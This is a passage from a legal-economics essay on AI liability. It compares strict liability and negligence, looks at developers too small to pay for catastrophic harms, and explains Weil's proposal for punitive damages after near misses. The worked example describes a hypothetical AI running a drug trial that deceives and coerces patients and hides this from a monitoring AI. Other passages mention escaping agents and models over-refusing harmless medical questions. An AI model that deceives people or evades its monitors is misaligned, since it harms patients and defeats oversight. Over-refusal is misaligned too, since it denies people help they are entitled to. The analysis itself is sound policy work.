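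Strict liability correctly kept the $8 million release off the market, because it benefited only the developer. If the release were a diagnostic service that also gave patients $20 million of benefits the developer does not collect as revenue, it would leave society $15 million better off. A strictly liable developer would still expect to lose $5 million and would hold the service back, but under negligence it would release it. The developer might be able to raise its price, since patients who gain a lot should be willing to pay. The objection to strict liability is therefore strongest for benefits that are hard to turn into revenue, such as the safety research that outsiders can do on an open model.

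Liability also affects small decisions about how a model behaves. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will make the model refuse too often.

An English judge said in 1880 that the law ought to suppress a dangerous machine if it does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does. Weil argues instead that if a model benefits the public in ways its developer cannot charge for, the government should pay for those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Weil regards excusing developers from paying for the harm they cause as a poorly targeted subsidy, and it is worth most to the developer whose models do the most harm. Shavell also prefers strict liability combined with subsidies.

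Ramakrishnan answers that no government could target the subsidy finely enough. Suppose the developer of the diagnostic service receives a general research grant of $20 million. It can keep the grant and still drop the service, avoiding a $5 million loss. To change that decision, the government would have to pay for the service itself. It would also have to pay for each useful answer about medicine, and for each piece of code that a criminal could misuse but most people would not. Running such a scheme would take a lot of expertise, and Ramakrishnan thinks no legislature will create one soon.

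This is a good argument against strict liability for everything a model does, a rule that *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also opposes. It is less persuasive for the most dangerous capabilities. Very few people who benefit from a general-purpose model need it to design a new pathogen, so the public loses little if fear of liability makes the developer block that use.

### Drawing a line around dangerous capabilities

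A narrower rule would make developers strictly liable only for harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan agrees that the ability to design new pathogens would count, and that the ability to send emails efficiently would not, even if a criminal used it to spread malware. Computer security capabilities are harder to classify. The ability to attack critical infrastructure autonomously and kill thousands of people might count. It is less clear how a court should treat a model that can find weaknesses in sophisticated software, or one that can find them only in simple software.

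Ramakrishnan concludes that a court could draw this line only by asking how dangerous each capability is, as it would in an ordinary negligence case. He also expects strict liability to become less attractive as such capabilities spread. Once many models can carry out serious cyberattacks, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers. A strictly liable developer would pay for the additional attacks, with no reduction for the ones its model prevented.

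A legislature could avoid classifying capabilities by applying strict liability only to harms above a certain size. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) does this in a model bill that likens frontier AI to abnormally dangerous activities. The maker of the programming tutor would then not be strictly liable for a stolen wallet, but could be for a catastrophe that a former pupil caused.

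Other scholars would choose the rule according to how people use the AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence to some uses and harms, and products liability, strict liability or special statutes to others. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, considers what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. Logue would not hold developers strictly liable for clients' losses from an AI financial adviser, because a falling market hurts many clients at once and the developer cannot prevent it. By the same reasoning, strict liability makes more sense for a model that escapes during testing, since nobody is better placed than the developer to reduce that risk, though it is unclear whether anyone could insure it.

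### Treating a malfunction as evidence

Ramakrishnan's proposal to let the jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour comes from an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the victim does not have to find out which worker dropped it, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless.

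A judge will ordinarily end a negligence case before it reaches the jury if the plaintiff has no evidence of what the defendant did wrong. Under Ramakrishnan's proposal, the model's behaviour would be enough evidence to get to the jury, which could still decide for the developer. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Either would help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert witness. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, and may own shares in them or rely on them for access to models, so they might not want to testify against a developer.

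The inference is reasonable if this sort of behaviour usually results from carelessness. But Weil is worried about behaviour that even careful developers cannot prevent. If that is common, a malfunction is weak evidence of carelessness, and a developer with thorough test records has a good defence. The plaintiff would then have to argue that releasing such an unpredictable model was itself careless, and it is uncertain how often that would succeed.

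The definition of a malfunction matters too. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, observes that developers usually write safety goals in absolute terms, such as "filter harmful content". If any departure from the developer's intention is a malfunction, then every harmful output that gets past the filter is a malfunction, however good the filter. Under strict products liability, the developer would have to pay for each of these failures, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax" on safety measures. Ramakrishnan's proposal mostly avoids this tax because it covers only clearly unacceptable behaviour, and even then the developer could win by showing that it took care.

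### Reasons not to look for danger

If a developer tests its model for a danger and finds it, a plaintiff can later use the results to show that the model was capable of causing the injury and that the developer knew. That knowledge can also expose the developer to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan points out that makers of toxic substances have had the same reason not to investigate their products. Regulators in the chemical and car industries can counter this incentive by requiring tests or reports, but he sees nothing comparable for AI.

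Under negligence, running a test can make a developer liable for an accident that would otherwise have been excused. If nobody knew that a certain kind of model would deceive its operators, no developer was careless in failing to guard against it. The first developer to discover the problem loses that excuse. But a developer that skips the tests its competitors run will look careless. Negligence law therefore encourages routine tests more than new ones, although new tests are more likely to reveal unfamiliar dangers.

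Strict liability gives a developer more reason than negligence does to find and fix dangers, because the developer must pay for harm even if it was careful. But it also gives the developer more to lose from evidence that its model was responsible. Suppose criminals use a model to do $10 million of harm, and victims can trace $8 million of it to the model if the developer keeps logs, but only $2 million if it doesn't. A strictly liable developer saves $6 million by having no logs, which it can arrange by releasing the model's weights for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability discourages this, because a court might find that the developer chose the riskier kind of release without a good reason.

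Lawsuits also bring information to light. To prove negligence, plaintiffs' lawyers investigate how a company made its decisions. The complaint in the Raine case alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch before Google. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational harm can deter a company more than the money it has to pay. Under strict liability, lawyers could win without uncovering how the company made its decisions, though they would still look for this evidence if they wanted punitive damages.

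Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that harmed someone pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired competent independent investigators. He doubts this would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks beforehand, with outsiders checking that they do it properly.

### Which rule is closer to cause-neutral?

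Strict liability comes closer than negligence to guarding against AI harm of any cause, provided that it covers misuse. A strictly liable developer would pay for harm done by a criminal whom better screening would have stopped, and for harm done by a runaway agent that nobody knew how to control, so it would have a reason to invent safeguards that courts would not yet require. Weil notes that van der Merwe and colleagues, who worry that strict liability might hinder innovation, accept that negligence does not provide this incentive.

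But if courts extended the existing doctrine, it would probably not cover misuse. If they still excluded dangers that come from improper use, a developer would be strictly liable when its own agents escaped, but liable only for negligence when a criminal used its model. It would then pay for a larger share of the harm from loss of control than of the harm from misuse. It might neglect the more valuable safeguard, like the developer in the earlier example that bought containment but not the filter against criminals.

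Extending strict liability to misuse would correct this, but it would also greatly restrict useful services. A developer cannot easily tell the beginner who will steal from a cryptocurrency wallet from the thousands who just want to learn programming, so it may teach all of them less. Suppressing runaway behaviour would restrict useful services less, because hardly anyone benefits when an agent breaks into a stranger's computer on its own initiative. It would still make some agents less useful, since persistence also helps with legitimate tasks.

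Neither rule would remove the differences between physical and financial harm, or between hosted and downloaded models. Limiting strict liability to catastrophes would protect most everyday services from it, but the rule would then apply to the harms developers are least able to pay for. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability gives developers less reason to take care than negligence does for those harms.

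## Harms larger than a company can pay for

Strict liability works less well for the largest harms because a company pays none of the damages beyond the amount that bankrupts it. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay a damages award in full, and even a very rich company is judgment-proof if the harm is large enough.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how limited assets weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million may decide to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose at most $100 million.

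Let p be the probability of an accident, H the harm it would do and A the company's assets. Society's expected harm is p × H. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay only

p × min(A, H)

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two. If the company can pay in full, the two amounts are equal. If it can't, it counts only the fraction A/H of the harm. A company with $10 billion that might do $100 billion of damage has a tenth of the incentive it should have to make the accident less likely.

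Suppose the developer deciding how thoroughly to test a model that might do $100 million of damage has only $40 million. Under strict liability, skipping the tests leaves a 15% chance of losing that $40 million, for an expected cost of $6 million. Moderate testing costs $3 million and leaves a 10% chance of losing $40 million, for an expected cost of $7 million, so the developer skips the tests. It also releases the model, because the $8 million it would earn is more than the $6 million it expects to lose, even though the expected harm is $15 million.

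Negligence does better here. Moderate testing costs $3 million and frees the developer from all liability, so the developer does it, though as before it also releases a model that it should have held back. Moderate testing is worthwhile for a developer with more than $20 million under negligence, compared with more than $60 million under strict liability. Shavell proves that, in general, negligence starts to produce proper care at a lower level of assets, because care removes the liability instead of just making it less likely. Below that level, a company behaves as it would under strict liability.

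Limited assets do even more to weaken the incentive to keep a disaster small. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of $1 trillion of property damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer chooses the more profitable release, because it would lose everything in either disaster. For the same reason, it would pay nothing for an emergency shutdown system that could reduce a $5 trillion disaster to a $1 trillion one.

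### Three levels of safety

Ramakrishnan gives a fuller example, in which a developer with $5 billion has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%. An advanced regime costs $50 million in total and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million in total and cuts it to 0.1%. The table shows the consequences in millions of dollars.

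| Safety regime | Cost of safety | Risk | Expected harm | Total cost to everyone | Developer's expected damages (strict liability) | Developer's total cost (strict liability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 2,010 | 50 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 25 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 400 | 5 | 205 |

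Each step up saves society more than it costs, and the comprehensive regime is the best for society. Under strict liability, the developer stops at the basic regime because the advanced one would cost it another $40 million and reduce its expected damages by only $25 million, even though it would reduce expected harm to everyone else by $1 billion.

Under a negligence rule where courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care, a developer that adopts it would spend $50 million and owe nothing even if the catastrophe happened. With the basic regime it would expect to lose $60 million, so it would adopt the advanced one.

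Ramakrishnan writes that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but the figures don't support this. Even with no safety measures, the developer expects to lose only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it would not spend $200 million to avoid that loss. If courts required the comprehensive regime, the developer would ignore the requirement and return to the basic regime. Courts would therefore get more safety from this developer by setting a lower standard of care than they should. They are unlikely to do so on purpose, because the standard does not ordinarily depend on the defendant's wealth.

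Even the step to the advanced regime makes sense for a developer only if it knows in advance what courts will require, can prove that it complied, and believes that a jury looking at $200 billion of damage will find it not liable. Ramakrishnan thinks that, given the stakes, even modestly better odds of escaping liability would be a strong incentive. But the developer itself can lose only $5 billion. If it would certainly lose in court with the basic regime, it should pay for the advanced one only if that raises its chance of winning above 60%.

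His other argument does not depend on these figures. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that following best practice offers some protection from insolvency. They cannot say this under strict liability, so they have less influence, and more decisions fall to businesspeople and programmers who may worry less about the risk. This is plausible, though the lawyers' influence helps most with dangers that already have a best practice.

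Economists disagree on whether negligence works better than strict liability for companies near insolvency. Shavell assumed that taking care requires effort, not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a 2002 paper, finds that if care costs money, strict liability can lead companies to take more care than negligence does. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway, so safety effectively costs it less. But Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that this discount matters less the rarer the accident. In the example, the discount lowers the cost of the advanced regime by well under $1 million.

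### Bankruptcy, broken courts and extinction

Weil distinguishes three situations in which damages cannot compensate for the harm. A catastrophe that killed a million people might bankrupt the developer and exhaust its insurance, even if the courts still worked. A more disruptive catastrophe might leave no functioning legal system, and human extinction would leave nobody to sue.

United States agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million when they weigh the benefits of a regulation, so a million deaths come to about $10 trillion. Weil told AXRP that tort awards tend to be somewhat lower, because they mostly leave out what a life is worth to the person who loses it. Even at those lower values, damages for a million deaths would be far more than any developer could pay.

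The formula overstates how much liability deters developers in the other two situations. A developer that kills a million people can at least expect to lose everything in court. If the disaster leaves no working courts, the developer pays no damages, however rich it is. Its owners would suffer with everyone else, but the law would add no penalty. A negligence rule would not help either, because it rewards care with a chance of escaping liability, and the developer would face no liability anyway. Ramakrishnan's argument therefore applies only to disasters after which courts still function.

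Liability for smaller harms may still give developers some incentive to guard against larger ones. Trout argues that reducing the risk of lesser catastrophes should also reduce the risk of existential ones where the two are correlated. For example, better containment might stop both an agent that would shut down a hospital network and one that would do something much worse. This incentive doesn't extend to safeguards that help only in the most extreme cases, because they save the developer no money.

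The limit on what a company can pay could also undermine cause-neutrality, even though it applies to any harm that is large enough, whatever the cause. Suppose misuse mostly leads to harms a developer can pay for, while loss of control accounts for most of the risk of extinction. A developer that cared only about damages would then spend too much of its safety budget on misuse. Nobody knows whether the risks divide this way.

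### How much is too much?

In a 2024 AXRP interview, Weil estimated that the current insurance market could cover at most about $10 billion in harm, or about 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life. Trout finds that the largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several policies, for a total of at most $20 billion in cover.

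The first draft of Weil's proposal set the limit at $1 trillion. Trout puts the surplus of all US property and casualty insurers (roughly, the capital they hold beyond what they expect to pay out) at about $1.1 trillion. A single claim of that size would use up nearly all of it, so $1 trillion was never a realistic figure for one company's cover. Weil treats the limit as an open question, and would now start with a low figure and let developers raise it by buying more insurance. If a developer managed to buy a $100 billion policy, its limit would become $100 billion.

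The choice of limit matters because Weil's punitive damages for near misses would charge developers only for risks above it. If the limit were $1 trillion, courts would leave a possible $200 billion disaster to ordinary damages, which no insurer would cover and many developers could not pay.

A court needs to know how much a particular developer could pay from its own resources plus its insurance, not just the insurance limit. Google, for example, could pay for a $30 billion harm, which is too large for any policy Trout found. The total a developer could pay varies enormously from one company to another.

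### Can today's developers pay?

In 2025, Trout considered whether the leading AI companies could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, clearly could, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions.

OpenAI and Anthropic looked much weaker financially. Investors valued Anthropic at around $60 billion, and its revenue was running at about $2 billion a year. They valued OpenAI at $300 billion, but by one estimate it had lost $5 billion in 2024. Trout thought either company might be able to raise the money from investors after a disaster, if they were not frightened off. Trout also counted the fortune of xAI's founder, Elon Musk, in that company's favour. But shareholders are not ordinarily liable for their company's debts, so Musk's fortune would help victims only if he chose to put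 more money in.

Anthropic's financial position has since changed greatly. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the filing that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A $20 billion liability would take less than a sixth of the remaining money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. The company recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares.

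Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer is therefore a poor model of Anthropic today. In that example, any developer with more than $37.5 billion to lose would choose the comprehensive regime even under strict liability, although $37.5 billion is less than a fifth of the $200 billion harm. A judgment-proof company will still buy a safeguard that is cheap enough relative to the risk it removes. It neglects expensive ones, and the larger the possible harm, the more worthwhile safeguards it neglects.

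Anthropic may not keep its $131 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November the company had promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers and the people it had harmed would compete for whatever was left.

That is bad for the victims, but it does not make Anthropic's owners any less careful, because they lose the money no matter who receives it. They also have much more to lose than the company's cash. Nolan writes that, according to press reports, Anthropic wanted a valuation of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. The sale was still pending on November 17, when the company filed its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Owners who expected to lose shares worth $1.5 trillion in a bankruptcy would have good reason to avoid even a $200 billion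 harm.

Victims could not count on collecting anything like $1.5 trillion, because most of a valuation like that reflects future profits, which may disappear if the company's model has just killed thousands of people. Trout observes that the startups' assets are mostly intangible or consist of their staff, who can join a competitor because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

The contrast between Google and Anthropic has narrowed, and it was always small for the very largest harms. Damages for a million deaths would be several times the market value of either company. Smaller developers are now the most likely to be judgment-proof for smaller catastrophes. In mid-2025, the French company Mistral was valued at about $6 billion and had annual revenue of roughly $30 million. If dangerous capabilities spread as Ramakrishnan expects, companies of this size will have them too. Because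 these companies have less to lose, they will expect to pay less than Google for creating the same risk, which gives them a cost advantage.

### Do founders fear ruin and death?

One objection to the simple model is that it assumes a company cares only about the money it has now, and leaves out future profits and everything its leaders value besides money. Trout makes a version of this objection. Trout's intuition is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. Trout concludes that limited assets are not the industry's main problem.

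This is an intuition about two unusual men. Trout acknowledges that studies of environmental damage in other industries have found strong evidence that companies take less care when they could not pay for the harm. Trout's scepticism also doesn't imply that founders will be careful enough without liability. Trout thinks other pressures, above all the race for market share, push them further towards carelessness.

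Fear of ruin is one of those pressures. A catastrophe can ruin a startup, but so can a competitor getting ahead and investors leaving. To use invented figures, suppose that delaying a model for six months has a 20% chance of destroying the company, while releasing it now has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that destroys the company. A founder who cared only about the company's survival would release the model now. Trout suspects that falling behind feels like the most real danger to many startups.

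Fear of death gives founders some reason to avoid causing human extinction, since they would die too. But as Weil said on AXRP, a founder's own death matters less to the founder than the deaths of eight billion people should. If a release had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, a founder who valued their own life at $10 billion, a thousand times the figure that agencies use, would pay $10,000 to avoid that chance. The expected loss for everyone alive, valued at the agencies' $10 million each, would be $80 billion. A founder who also believes that a competitor will soon release something equally dangerous may think even the $10,000 would be wasted.

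Founders may also care about other people, and some have structured their companies accordingly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Its seven co-founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust with no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the board. This structure lets the company's leaders spend more on safety than its expected damages would justify.

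Concern for humanity does not oblige AI developers to stop racing each other. Mowshowitz interprets the same filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its competitors if it doesn't use AI to build better AI. Trout cites reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them only after release. Concern for humanity has probably made some of these companies more careful than their financial interests alone would have, but nobody can say by how much, and a developer without that concern can still compete with them.

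Shavell suggests the threat of prison as another way to deter people who have too little money at stake. A prison sentence does not get shorter when the company runs out of money, so it could deter an executive whom damages would not. But it also requires a working court after the disaster. For harms that would leave no court, a developer can only pay beforehand, through damages for near misses or premiums on compulsory insurance.

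## Charging for catastrophic risk when a near miss occurs

Weil wants courts to make a developer pay punitive damages for the catastrophic risk it took, on top of compensating the victims, when its model causes harm that could easily have been much worse. Weil calls such an incident a near miss or a warning shot. A court can collect these damages after a near miss because courts still function and the developer still has money.

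Weil first posted the proposal in January 2024, as *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish the current version in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. The 2024 draft starts from the claim that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes that nobody could pay compensation for. If that is right, ordinary damages leave out most of the risk even when courts award them perfectly. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), which examines AI and American insurance markets, also recommends wider punitive damages for catastrophic, uninsurable risks.

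### Making up for cases that escape

The proposal adapts an economic theory of punitive damages that A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1998. Companies often escape liability for harm they have done, because victims don't sue or can't prove who was responsible. If a company compensates only the victims who hold it liable, it expects to pay less than the harm it causes. Under the theory, the total award should therefore be H/p, where H is the harm and p is the chance of being held liable. Of this, H is compensation and the rest is punitive damages.

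For example, if a model defrauds people of $10,000 each, and one victim in five traces the fraud to the developer and wins in court, that victim should receive $50,000, of which $40,000 is punitive damages. The developer then pays an average of $10,000 per fraud, which equals the harm each one causes.

This multiplier could also make liability more cause-neutral. In an earlier example, a developer refused to buy a worthwhile $2 million filter against criminals because victims of misuse recovered only 30% of their losses. If they recovered so little because only 30% of victims could trace the harm, a court could multiply each successful claim by 10/3. The filter would then save the developer $5 million in damages, equal to the full harm it prevents, so the developer would buy it.

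The theory does not require blameworthy conduct. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should award punitive damages even without egregious conduct when a defendant has previously escaped liability, by design or by luck. Weil's proposal likewise depends on courts or legislatures dropping the requirement of malice or recklessness, because a developer can create a catastrophic risk without either.

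The multiplier does not work for the catastrophe itself. If no court would be left to hold the developer liable, p is zero and no award is large enough. If the catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, multiplying the award adds nothing to what it pays. Weil proposes adding the damages that could not be collected after a catastrophe to the award for a smaller accident arising from the same danger.

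### A drug trial that goes wrong

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. When it has trouble recruiting patients honestly, it deceives and coerces them into taking part instead of telling the people in charge. It hides this from a less capable but more trusted AI that is supposed to monitor it. Some patients suffer severe side effects and sue.

Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted the system to do this. They were also lucky to find out through a less harmful failure. The system may have had narrow goals, planned only a short way ahead or understood little about its own situation. One that understood more might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far more ambitious than fill a clinical trial. The people who released the system could not have been confident beforehand that it would fail in the less harmful way.

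In Weil's example, 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which, divided among the patients, gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation. The punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, far above what courts usually allow.

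The defendant can be a company other than the one that trained the model. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Weil about a model that one company trains, a second adapts and a third sells. Weil replied that victims could potentially sue all three. In some states, they could collect the full award from any one company, which could then recover part of it from the others. In other states, each company would pay only in proportion to its fault.

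A patient who receives $20.1 million for a $100,000 injury is overcompensated, but the developer's incentive depends on how much it pays, regardless of who receives the money. The 2024 draft therefore considers sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would require legislation.

### Dividing the bill among the victims

Real victims would not all have the same injury, and some injuries reveal more about catastrophic risk than others. Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive damages in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post explaining the draft:

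S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected harm from the defendant's conduct that nobody could practically collect compensation for. In the drug trial it is $2 billion.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm from the defendant's conduct.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how much that risk falls when the defendant takes precautions against the injury.
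- EA is the average of this elasticity over all the compensable harm.

An elasticity of 1 means that precautions which halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe. If the same precautions reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

The elasticities matter when a model hurts people in more than one way. For example, the system in the drug trial might deceive 80 of the 100 patients and injure the other 20 by making arithmetic mistakes in their doses. Precautions against deception reduce the catastrophic risk in proportion, so EP is 1 for the first group. Checking the arithmetic does not reduce that risk, so EP is 0 for the second. The average over all 100 patients is 0.8. Each deceived patient receives $2 billion × 1/100 × 1/0.8, or $25 million. The other 20 receive only their compensation. The 80 awards total $2 billion, which is N.

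The awards add up to N on two conditions. CT must equal the sum of the plaintiffs' compensatory damages, which requires every victim to sue and win. EA must be an average weighted by the size of each harm. If the court gave the two kinds of injury equal weight, EA would be 0.5 instead of 0.8. Each deceived patient would then receive $40 million, and the developer would pay $3.2 billion for a $2 billion risk.

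The two elasticities affect the award only through their ratio, so the award can be large even when both are very small. Suppose arithmetic mistakes injured all 100 patients, and preventing such mistakes would reduce the catastrophic risk very slightly. EP and EA would then be equal, and the developer would owe the full $2 billion for an accident that had almost nothing to do with catastrophe. A court would therefore need a separate test of whether an accident counts as a near miss. Weil writes that punitive damages are for cases where a company's efforts to avoid the smaller harm would tend to reduce the uninsurable risk too, but the formula does not include that test.

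### A million deaths and eight billion

On AXRP, Weil described a release with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $10 million a life, the first risk adds $1 billion to N and the second adds $80 billion.

Extinction is a hundred times less likely than the other outcome but accounts for nearly 99% of the damages. A jury that put the chance of extinction at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1 million would add $800 billion instead of $80 billion, and one that put it at 1 in 10 million would add $8 billion. These figures count only people alive today. Weil considers the loss of all future civilisation part of the harm, and a court that tried to price that loss would arrive at a much larger number.

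An $80 billion award is eight times the $10 billion that Weil thought insurers could cover. Google could probably pay it, and so could Anthropic with its $131 billion, but a company like Mistral could not pay even the $1 billion from its revenue. A developer that can't pay the punitive damages is judgment-proof for the near miss as well as the catastrophe.

### Expected harm or actual harm?

The size of the award depends heavily on whether CT means the compensable harm the developer should have expected when it released the model or the harm the model went on to do. The two can differ greatly, because most releases with some chance of a near miss will not have one.

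Suppose a model has an N of $1 billion and a 10% chance of a near miss that does $50 million of compensable harm. Before any near miss, the expected compensable harm is $5 million. If CT is this expected harm, the victims' $50 million is ten times CT, so a near miss costs the developer ten times N, or $10 billion, in punitive damages. The developer has a 10% chance of paying this, so its expected payment is $1 billion, equal to N. If CT is instead the $50 million of harm actually done, the punitive damages are only $1 billion, and the expected payment is $100 million, a tenth of N.

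This difference can decide whether the developer buys a safeguard. A $200 million safeguard that removed the whole catastrophic risk would be worth buying under the first reading, because it would save the developer $1 billion in expected punitive damages. Under the second reading it would save only $100 million, so the developer would not buy it.

The table adds a third possibility, in which the developer halves the chance of a near miss but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. For example, the developer might train a model not to deceive patients in clinical trials without changing how the model would behave if it had a chance to escape human control.

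| Meaning of CT | Chance of a near miss | CT | Punitive award after a near miss | Expected punitive payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm expected beforehand | 10% | $5 million | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Harm expected beforehand | 5% | $2.5 million | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Harm actually done | 10% | $50 million | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Harm actually done | 5% | $50 million | $1 billion | $50 million |

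If CT is the expected harm, suppressing near misses does not reduce the developer's expected punitive payment, because the developer pays more for each near miss that remains. If CT is the actual harm, suppressing near misses saves the developer $50 million without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

Weil's post defines CT as the total *expected* compensable harm, but Weil later writes that estimating it only requires working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. The drug-trial figures use actual harm, since the 100 awards of $20 million add up to exactly N. If the developer had faced only a 10% chance of such an accident, using expected harm would have given each patient $200 million.

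Weil's aims, however, require expected harm. The stated goal is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, and an award of N after a near miss achieves this only if a near miss is certain. Weil also claims that measures that reduce compensable harm without reducing N would not lower the expected punitive payment unless they eliminated compensable harm entirely. The table shows that this is true when expected harm is used. When actual harm is used, it is true of measures that make a near miss less severe, but not of measures that make one less likely.

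Reading N as expected harm also follows from Polinsky and Shavell's theory. When a near miss happens, Weil's developer pays N divided by the chance of a near miss, just as the fraudster in their theory pays the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. Unlike the fraudster, the developer pays for harm that has not occurred.

There is also a practical reason to prefer expected harm, which is that the harm expected at release does not change, though a jury would have to estimate it. Nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded, and it may go on hurting people for years after the first trial, so the jury in that trial would not know the total harm. Weil presumes that a court can count the harm because a model will come off the market once its misalignment is revealed, but a downloaded model would stay in use.

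The drawback is that the awards can be too large for a developer to pay. For the 1-in-a-million extinction risk, with a 10% chance of a near miss, the correct award would be $800 billion. A developer with $131 billion could pay in full only if the chance of a near miss had been at least 61%.

Weil acknowledges a limit of this kind, which depends on how many warning shots occur for every uninsurable catastrophe. If there are 1,000, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount that insurers will cover. If insurers will cover up to $10 billion, that is enough for a catastrophe that kills a million people. With only 10 warning shots per catastrophe, it is enough for one that kills 10,000, and extinction would need 8 million warning shots.

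This ratio again assumes that CT is expected harm. If a catastrophe is a thousandth as likely as a near miss, then N divided by the chance of a near miss is a thousandth of the harm from the catastrophe, and the developer can pay that amount if it is below the developer's limit. If CT were actual harm, the frequency of near misses would not affect the size of an award.

### What the developer should have known

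By the trial, the jury knows more about the model than its developer did at release. Some of this raises the estimated risk, because the model has turned out to be misaligned or easy to misuse, and some lowers it, because the developer will probably withdraw or retrain the model and the catastrophe did not happen. Weil would have the jury set both aside and estimate N as a reasonable person would have at release, using what the developer knew or should have known.

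The award is meant to influence the decision to release, so a developer that took a 1-in-a-million risk of extinction should expect to pay for that risk, whether the model later looks harmless or terrifying. A jury that used hindsight could make the same mistake as the judge in the earlier example who looked only at the house fire. The words "should have known" prevent a developer from reducing the award by skipping tests that a reasonable developer would have run.

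But to set punitive damages with this estimate, the court has to decide what a reasonable developer would have believed, which is the kind of question strict liability was supposed to avoid. A danger that nobody could reasonably have foreseen would add nothing to N, even if it was real.

Weil is less consistent about how a jury should use the accident itself. One defence of the proposal is that a jury, unlike a regulator, can learn from the way a system failed how risky it was to release. Yet Weil insists in the post that experts should not change their probability estimates because of the accident. On AXRP, Weil suggested a compromise: a jury can learn something from the failure about what the developer knew or should have known, but should be careful not to infer too much. For example, if the system in the drug trial lied in a way that a routine test would have caught, the jury can conclude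 that the developer should have known it was deceptive. If no available test would have caught the lie, the jury should ignore it when estimating N.

Any estimate of the risk will be rough, and Weil expects each side to bring its own experts. They would argue about the risk from one system, which is a narrower question than whether AI in general will cause human extinction. Weil does not think juries need to be accurate, as long as they are not biased in one direction. If half of juries award $500 million for a $1 billion risk and the other half award $1.5 billion, developers will still expect to pay $1 billion. This works only if developers can afford the high awards, since a company with only $1 billion would pay an average of $750 million.

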